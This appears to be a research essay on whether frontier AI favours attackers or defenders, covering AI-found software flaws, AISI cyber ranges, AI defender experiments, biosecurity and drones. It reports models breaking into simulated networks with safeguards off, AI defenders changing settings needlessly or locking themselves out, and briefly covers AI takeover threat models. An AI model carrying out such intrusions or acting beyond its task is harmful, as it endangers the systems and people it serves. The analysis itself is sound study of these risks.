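The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that publishing twice as many flaws did not lead to a large wave of attacks, though it could have given attackers twice as many targets. The counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise. The number of zero-days may still fall later, since attackers probably developed most of those they used in the summer of 2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so six months is too short to detect even a substantial fall.

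Public exploit code, meaning working demonstrations of how to use a flaw, grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had more material but did not use more of it. Mosk's explanation is that they have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. AI agents could raise that capacity cheaply. The rise that the NCSC reported in November was in attacks that used AI against known weaknesses, as one would expect if attackers' capacity were starting to grow.

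### The queue for repairs

Other counts also show the surge in disclosures. The 21 major software organizations that the research group Epoch AI (2026) tracks published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI cautions that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that disclosures across all software were more than 46% above forecast by mid-year, based on a forecast by FIRST, the association of incident response teams.

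These totals show only what came out of the process. The best source on what is still stuck in it is the dashboard Anthropic (2026) keeps of flaws its models find in open-source projects. A message archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's May figures.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
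| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws awaiting a patch tripled between the two dates, even though the share patched doubled, because the total reported grew by about 3,500 and the total patched by about 530. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

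The real backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than the table suggests. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without any outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Recent reports are still within the 90-day window, and Anthropic can miss fixes that a project makes quietly. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the two dates are not perfectly comparable.

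In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found "something fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. A later check by the security company VulnCheck gives his complaint some support. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined by November, but a confirmed bug may not be dangerous, and leaving a harmless one unpatched does little harm.

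Maintainers spend their time working out which reported flaws are dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, stopped paying bounties in February 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports of invented flaws. Later reports were mostly sound, but there were still too many. According to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each takes hours or days to assess and few include a fix, though fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. Projects therefore lack the capacity to assess reports more than the capacity to write fixes. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

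Many open-source projects have little money to hire help (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). According to a Linux Foundation survey, poor AI submissions hit the largest projects hardest, and those projects' maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Much of the web depends on open-source software; the programming language PHP, for example, powers nearly 70% of websites (Quintin, 2026, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*).

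Stenberg also complains of duplicate reports, which arise because several people run the same tools on the same code. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they are also a sign that separate searches find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps defenders, provided the maintainer fixes the flaw before an attacker uses it.

Whoever runs the AI can do more of the sorting before reporting flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Repair also goes much faster when the finder owns the code. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own software. This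 probably explains why Mosk's firms kept pace while the open-source queue grew. The firms have paid staff who can approve a change, whereas a volunteer project has to find someone with spare time.

### New flaws and missing updates

There is little evidence on how many new flaws AI-written code adds. AI coding tools increase "security debt", the known weaknesses that a project has yet to fix, according to a Linux Foundation study described in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). That is a reason to doubt that the total number of flaws is falling everywhere, but it does not provide a rate of new flaws to compare with the rate of repair. Neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's dashboard shows how many of the flaws they count came from AI.

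A finished fix can also fail to reach users. Developers often correct a flaw in the main copy of their code but forget the older versions that people still run. Roi Nisimi, a security researcher, calls these "backport gaps". Finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Defenders can search for these gaps to complete their repairs, but attackers can use the same search to get a list of flaws that developers have already confirmed.

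Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is released is becoming harder for a similar reason. Open-source developers work in public, so a small change to the code may hint at a flaw before any announcement. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an article in which the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks. If he is right, a 90-day wait before disclosure protects users less than it used to, and projects need to release fixes much sooner.

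Faster releases help most where updates install automatically. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and automatic updates can deliver such fixes to a browser's users within days. Many hospitals and utilities run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. For them, a published fix can make things worse, because attackers learn of a flaw that will stay open. These organizations have to keep intruders away from the equipment or catch them once they are inside.

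## Can AI systems protect a live network from an AI intruder?

In a few tests, AI defenders have kept AI intruders out of a network altogether. In others, the defenders took down the services they were guarding, and one locked itself out of its own machines. There is little evidence, and the most useful part comes from a company that makes AI security agents. In the better-known tests, AI models took over simulated company networks that nobody was defending.

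### AISI's ranges from April to December 2026

The Last Ones was the first cyber range that an AI model completed. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

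| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
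| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the Zero Energy results could not be, because the older model failed every time on that network. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

Both Astra models cost $10 or $11 an hour to run, but the newer one was cheaper per run because it finished sooner. The security firm Irregular found a similar jump in its own tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a set built on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite".

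Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on its machines. AISI told the models to gain control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. It also ran the network without a security team, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

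Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack might be. The network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten equipment that companies accumulate. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could also have improved the models' results.

Zero Energy therefore measures how well a network's fixed protections work when nobody is monitoring it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours. At that pace, a security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had more than 14 hours to respond, but AISI could not test whether a team would have noticed.

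### Why defenders can't use AI the way attackers do

An AI defender could monitor a network all night and react in seconds, but the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September 2026 that organizations still cannot make it responsible for defending their networks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

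The argument, as Martin describes it, rests on two differences between attack and defense. Attackers get a clear signal when they succeed, which defenders often lack, and a defender's mistakes affect the live systems the organization depends on. A bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon wrote that a botched defense looks much like an attack to some board members.

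Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which gives up much of the speed that makes an AI defender attractive.

The claim about success signals applies better to detection than to repair. A defender can at least test a patch against a known attack, but a night without alerts may mean either that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed an attack.

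The point about mistakes is harder to get around, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on false alarms. Suppose an AI defender acts on every alarm without asking anyone. On average this pays only if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the harm that acting on a real alarm prevents, and C is the harm done by acting on a false one. Say that 1% of alarms are real and that stopping a real intrusion saves $1 million. Automatic action then pays only if a false alarm costs less than about $10,000. Disconnecting one laptop for an hour easily meets that limit, and disconnecting a hospital's patient records does not. If better AI raised the share of real alarms to 10%, the limit would rise to about $111,000, and the hospital could automate many more of its responses. These figures are invented, but they show that Chismon's obstacle shrinks as detection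 improves.

Under the NCSC's framework, defenders judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting a laptop does well on all five, because it affects one person, does little harm, touches nothing essential, has a known effect, and takes a minute to undo. Rewriting a whole company's firewall rules does badly on most of them. Chismon advises organizations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts, and to keep improving their security "the traditional way".

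The British government is nevertheless trying to build what Chismon says is not ready. Its planned Cyber Shield program would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that is the NCSC's parent, drew up the blueprint. According to Computer Weekly, the plan pairs "red" agents, which look for ways in, with "blue" agents, which close them, and neither would necessarily need human intervention.

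The pairing is a sensible way to supply the missing success signal. If a red agent gets in before a repair and fails afterward, the blue agent has a clear result to learn from. But another intruder might still succeed where the red agent failed, and the pairing does not by itself stop a repair from breaking a power company's billing system. The NCSC accepts that making autonomous defense safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem and plans to publish a research agenda on it.

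### Tests with an active defender

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) describes 23 matches between pairs of AI teams on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each team received an identical copy of a vulnerable machine. One agent on each team had full control of the team's machine and defended it, while another attacked the opponent's machine, knowing only its network address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services went down.

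Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw, and only 13 (28.3%) broke into the other side's machine. On that measure, defense did clearly better than attack. But only 11 teams (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept all their services running throughout, and only 7 (15.2%) did both without an intruder getting in. By either of these stricter measures, neither defense nor attack had a statistically clear advantage.

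Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. In some cases the defender had changed settings it had no reason to change. Teams won only three of the 11 matches that produced a winner by capturing a target file, and won the other eight by keeping their own services running better than their opponents did. These results are the best experimental support for Chismon's warning, although the matches took place about a year before it.

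The paper presents its results as a challenge to the view that AI favors attackers, but they are too limited to support that challenge. A sample of 46 teams could easily miss a real difference. The attackers were also weak. Intruders never entered 33 of the machines, but 26 of those had no patch that left all services running, so the defenders' work explains only part of that result. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that is far less capable than the models that solved Zero Energy.

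*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, used larger networks and stronger models. It first ran an AI attacker against undefended networks, then repeated the attack with AI defenders in place. The defenders strengthened the machines' security, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The researchers tried putting one defender at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, or a single one in the center with full control of everything. The table gives the results for the most effective arrangement on the first two networks, and for a frontier model defending the other two.

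| Simulated network | Attacker's success, undefended | Attacker's success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All target files | None |
| 30 machines | All target files | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 |

The attacker also took about three times as long on the company network when the network had a defender. These large effects are the best evidence so far that an AI system can protect a network from an AI intruder.

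Sessions on the first two networks lasted only 60 minutes, whereas the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so holding out for an hour is weak evidence that a defender could hold out for a weekend. The military and company exercises had no time limit, which makes the clean result on the military network more impressive. The researchers measured success by captured files and machines, which does not show whether ordinary staff could have kept working while the defender made changes around them. That problem defeated many teams in the Hack The Box matches.

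Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes AI security agents, led both studies, and the firm that supplied the military and company exercises took part in the second. Both companies have an interest in the result, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the work.

The second study also tested a smaller model, alias2-mini, which an organization can run on its own computers. When attacking, it captured none of the target files on one set of networks and only 1 of 27 on another. But it defended the smaller test networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and finished its first round of strengthening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. This is encouraging because it suggests that a defender with full control of a simple network may need much less skill than the intruder.

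On the company network, alias2-mini detected the intruder ten times faster than the frontier model and removed malicious software that the frontier model had left alone. But it then failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. Despite the faster detection, the intruder took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attack and defense to improve together because both sides use the same models. Their experiment compares defended and undefended networks at one point in time, so it can't show whether defenders will keep up with the next generation of attackers.

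Cisco's December 2026 comparison covers far more models but does not test them against each other. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes the 1,294 tasks on which the company tested 28 models. Most are attack tasks: 850 hacking puzzles and 229 break-ins to live systems with known flaws. The defensive tasks are 37 simulated incidents, with 325 questions about what the intruder did, and 178 real flaws to repair.

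OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had the best attack scores, solving 78.9% of the puzzles and completing 86.9% of the break-ins. Claude Opus 5.5 led on investigating incidents with 76.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 led on repair with 74.7% (Antipov, 2026, *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*). The systems did worst at searching Windows activity records for signs of an intruder, where the best systems answered 64.3% of questions correctly.

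The 86.9% for attack and 64.3% for defense come from different tasks, and Cisco could have raised or lowered either figure by choosing easier or harder ones, so the gap doesn't show that attack is ahead. The scores also don't establish the claim in Antipov's headline that GPT-6 is going on the attack while Claude takes up the defense. Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, in eight cases because their providers refused offensive tasks or do not offer them. Those ten models hold seven of the eight best defense scores, and they may be excellent attackers too.

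A provider can block a good deal of offensive work without making its model useless for defense. Safety filters on commercial models did block Hugging Face's requests when it needed help with its break-in, but on Cisco's defensive tasks, models whose providers refuse to help with attacks still did very well. Price was not much of a barrier. The cheapest model on the hacking puzzles, at 6 cents a task, solved 63.4% of them and beat the three most expensive models.

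Putting an AI defender inside Zero Energy would be more informative than any of these tests if the defender had to resist the intruder for several days while keeping services running.

### What attackers did in 2026

In August 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that attackers were already using AI to speed up attacks beyond what modern defenses can handle (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*). Palo Alto Networks sells defenses, and the public record at the time did not support a claim that strong. A month later, attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches. Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days either (2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*). Sanabria's explanation is that criminals can still get in through flaws that are many years old, and won't do extra work unless they have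 to.

On November 3 the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, while officials acknowledged that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in their use. Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements can both be true because the attacks it described did not rely on the new flaws. According to Martin, the attackers' AI agents were taking minutes to find mistakes such as forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years.

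The agents also search more thoroughly than people do, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. One of the tools was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

It is hard to judge how large the "marked rise" is, because Martin reports no figures from the agency. Current tools leave obvious signs of their activity, which makes AI-assisted attacks easy to recognize, so some of the rise may reflect better recognition rather than more attacks. The count could also be too low, since it would miss quieter attacks, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

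For now, the noise helps defenders, and the NCSC found that good basic practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The Zero Energy network followed much of that practice and still fell to both Astra models in every completed run, but those were OpenAI's strongest models without their safeguards. Criminals mostly rely on cheap open models or resold access. Basic precautions work against what most criminals have today, but they may not be enough once criminals have something like GPT-6.2 Astra.

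NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, NCSC says that frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organization. Its advice includes exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Organizations that fall behind

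Many organizations cannot patch within hours, and a better AI model would not by itself change that. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with old weaknesses that AI can now find. Replacing old equipment takes money and planned downtime, and a hospital or water company may have to wait years for both.

Staffing is a second obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, not counting cover for illness and vacation. A firm with a single IT worker has someone on watch for less than a quarter of the week. If an intruder as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run got in at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and the firm would not find out until Monday.

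An AI defender that works at night would help such a firm more than it would help a bank that already has a night shift. But the firm has nobody to approve the defender's actions or repair the damage from its mistakes. When alias2-mini locked itself out, a large company could have sent an engineer to let it back in. The organizations that would gain most from automated defense are therefore often the least able to supervise it.

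Money and staff are only part of the problem. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026) asked 8,000 security practitioners what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. Six in ten named something about their own organization, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or missing skills, rather than a technical limit. Cisco also sorted the respondents' organizations into four groups, with 8% in the best and 53% in the two weakest. The first finding deserves more trust because it does little to help Cisco sell technology, whereas Cisco designed the grading itself and gains if customers think they are behind.

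Neglect can also be a reasonable business decision. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that companies mostly try to behave rationally, and that past predictions of ever greater catastrophe contained a lot of hype. A company that expects to lose $20,000 a year to attacks has no commercial reason to spend $100,000 preventing them. Cheaper attacks raise the expected loss, but managers may not notice the increase until after a break-in. The company's loss also excludes the harm to customers and suppliers whose data it holds.

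As better-protected organizations improve their defenses, attackers who want easy money have more reason to target everyone else. Cyber Shield would do little directly for a small manufacturer or a dental practice, since the NCSC intends it for government networks and critical infrastructure.

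## Does the answer differ for biology and physical weapons?

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, but protecting people from a virus requires manufacturing each dose of vaccine, delivering it and persuading a person to take it. AI speeds up vaccine design much more than these later steps, so the evidence from software is a poor guide to biology. Attackers probably have the advantage in biology today. Some defenses could change that, but most have to be in place before an outbreak starts.

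### A patch and a vaccine, stage by stage

An Ebola outbreak provides recent figures for the comparison. On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the early response. Lurie and Kelland work for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

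| Stage | Software patch | Bundibugyo vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 45 minutes on average in DARPA's contest | First development contracts within two weeks |
| Testing | Minutes to days, on copies of the program | First volunteers 80 days after the first reported case; efficacy testing after more than six months |
| Manufacture | None, since copies are free | 14 days to make enough for the first trials |
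| Distribution | A download | Cold storage, transport, clinics and trained staff |
| Uptake | Automatic on many devices, slow in hospitals and utilities | Each person has to agree |

This was very fast for a vaccine. In the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, the wait for the first volunteers was more than twice as long, even though early work on a vaccine had already begun. The efficacy trial, which tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, started in October with a vaccine licensed for a related virus, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). On November 30, the trial added the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo. By then the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

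AI mostly shortens the first stage. It can propose vaccine designs, predict which will work and draft the paperwork for a trial. But if design took two of the 28 weeks between the declaration and the efficacy test, instant design would have saved only 7% of the time. AI could save more by picking better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers to develop an immune response and for some of them to encounter the virus. Lurie and Kelland add that local case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support a rollout even if an effective vaccine had been ready.

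Diagnostic tests can come sooner, because a swab needs less safety testing than an injection. In January 2020, German researchers designed a laboratory test for Covid-19 within days of the publication of the virus's genome. American public health laboratories then went weeks without reliable kits because problems in manufacturing and quality control had made the first batch faulty.

### How much AI helps with biological work

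An attacker also has to do physical work, which is the main reason to doubt that AI has already made biological attacks easy. The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on virus research. Half could use the best AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

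A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes that result less reassuring. It re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on step. But only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and the others had often gone wrong because the models gave them bad advice. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), though this may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly could have been the more able ones. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and nobody has published a trial of the same size with them.

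AI gives novices much more help when the whole task takes place on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study had just 57 participants. Models also outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of about 22%. The model did only slightly better than the previous one, and with its normal safeguards on, it refused every request in SecureBio's most hazardous test.

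Safeguards of this kind exist mainly on commercial chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. The report does not assess whether AI favors attack in biology. It discusses the offense-defense balance only for cyberattacks, where it says the outcome depends on choices about access, research funding and standards.

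Trained people may gain more from AI in absolute terms than novices, because they can already do the laboratory work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). However, Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

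### The asymmetry, and whether it can be reversed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology favors attack over defense. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for very many people. Unless they do so extremely fast, they will be too late to prevent much of the damage. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, where defense might keep up with attack if it gets enough investment.

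Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every five days, which is much faster than Ebola spreads. After 80 days, when the first Bundibugyo volunteers got their injections, the number would have doubled 16 times, to about 6.5 million. If AI brought the first injections forward by two weeks, there would be about 940,000 infections by then. But if other measures slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 26,000 at day 80, even if the vaccine came no sooner. Real outbreaks rarely grow this steadily, since people change their behavior when they are frightened, but slowing the spread early clearly matters a great deal.

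The case for reversing the asymmetry rests largely on this point. Amodei thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, but expects prevention to remain the main protection until it does. Some people in biosecurity are more confident that innovation could make defense dominant. The Course Correct accepts that widely available vaccines and treatments would make a successful pandemic much harder to cause, but doubts that protective technology will do much to stop great powers from using biological weapons. That objection has some merit, because a state can study its rival's defenses and design weapons to evade them, which a lone attacker would struggle to do.

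An attacker can evade a vaccine by changing the virus, but evading an air filter is much harder because the filter can catch airborne viruses whatever their genes. Defenses that work against unknown pathogens are therefore biology's best prospect for the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires.

### Defenses that work on unknown pathogens

DNA screening comes earliest. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and investigate any match. This is a natural place to check because a digital design can't hurt anyone until it becomes physical material. The present system is very unreliable. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. AI design software can also propose a sequence that works like a known threat but does not resemble it. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single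 Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), researchers showed that existing screening tools could miss such variants, then fixed the gap they found.

Screening DNA orders costs each provider money in software, staff time and delays, so a provider that skips it can charge less than the others. American screening rules do not bind the whole private market, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines, which a rule for mail-order companies would not cover. Attackers can also avoid one country's rules by ordering from another, which is a matter for international agreement.

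Wastewater and genetic surveillance can reveal a release sooner, though they cannot prevent it. Infected people shed genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor. In 2022, sewage samples in London contained poliovirus although nobody there had developed paralysis. In that case, laboratories were looking for a known virus. To find an unknown one, they have to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for sequences that are becoming more common. This costs more because most of the material belongs to harmless bacteria, but AI is well suited to the task. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about seven times smaller. Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Belfer Center considers American outbreak detection still too reactive.

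Protective masks work immediately and on any airborne pathogen. A certified N95 respirator filters at least 95% of test particles, though air leaks around the edges if it fits badly. Reusable respirators seal better and last for months. At an assumed price of $30 each, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. But factories could not make them all in the first weeks of an emergency. People also have to keep wearing them, and many stopped during Covid-19.

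Air filtering asks less of the people it protects. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus is roughly

concentration = virus released per hour ÷ volume of air cleaned per hour

If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour and a filter cleans it another four times, the concentration of airborne pathogens falls to a third of what it would be with ventilation alone. A portable cleaner for one room costs a few hundred dollars. Hospitals and factories with clean rooms already use good filtration, but most offices and schools have much less. Their owners would pay for the equipment and electricity, while much of the benefit would go to other people.

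Germicidal light destroys the genetic material of microbes in the air. Conventional ultraviolet lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers point them at the upper part of a room. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue, which should allow them to shine on occupied spaces. They kill airborne microbes quickly in test chambers, but there is much less evidence that they reduce infections in ordinary buildings. They also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, and Amodei lists the technology as a subject for research investment.

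These measures can work together. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, masks block 40% of transmission, and cleaner air blocks half of the rest:

3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

Each infected person now infects fewer than one other, so the outbreak shrinks. But if half of all transmission happens at home, where nobody wears a mask or runs a filter, each infected person infects 1.5 + (1.5 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.95 others, and the outbreak keeps growing. Filters and masks would also have done little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with bodily fluids.

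### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI's biodefense program is the clearest attempt so far to give biological defenders better AI than attackers have. The company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026 and started Rosalind Biodefense in May. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers vetted developers free use of the model for work such as surveillance, epidemic modeling and non-drug measures. Selected government partners in the United States and allied countries can get access through a separate route.

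OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists some of the first users. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building DNA screening based on what a sequence does instead of what it resembles, which would address the weakness that AI-designed variants exploit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help scientists choose and test possible countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in protein engineering. CEPI also has access, including for its work on the Ebola outbreak.

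So far, these are partners and plans, with no measured effect on how quickly anyone detects or stops a disease. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its biological models do more good than harm, though it is candid about the limits. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and trust. It calls for better respiratory protection and cleaner air, but others would have to buy and install the equipment.

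### Drones and other physical weapons

The costs of attack and interception are easier to compare for drones. Suppose, in round numbers, that an attack drone costs $30,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $3 million. Recent wars have produced gaps of about that size, a ratio of 1 to 100. A defender with $300 million of missiles would run out after 100 drones, which cost the attacker $3 million.

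Cheaper interceptors can reverse this. Ukraine has built small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If each one costs $5,000 and has a 50% chance of hitting its target, destroying one attacker costs $10,000 on average, and the ratio becomes 3 to 1 in the defender's favor. A fair comparison also has to include the cost of radar, crews and protecting many sites. It should count the value of what the drone would have destroyed as well, since a $3 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $500 million power station.

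AI helps both attackers and defenders with physical weapons. Self-steering drones need no radio link that a defender could jam, while self-steering interceptors let the defender pursue many more targets. Amodei fears that a powerful AI could coordinate millions of armed drones into an unbeatable army. But such an army would need factories, which other states can see and count more easily than small laboratories.

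Drones and viruses differ most when a defense partly fails. If 10% of drones get through, they do roughly 10% of the damage the whole attack would have done, whereas a virus that gets through can multiply. Chemical weapons are like drones in this way. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the gas did not spread from person to person. Nuclear weapons can kill far more people, but they require rare materials that an AI cannot supply by giving advice.

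### Does losing one domain mean losing everything?

Some people who study AI takeover conclude from such differences that if attackers can win in a single domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, then defenders lose everything, however well they do elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to any irreversible catastrophe.

The logic is correct. Good computer security does not compensate for bad biosecurity. But the argument does not show that any such domain exists, because it depends almost entirely on what "sufficient" means.

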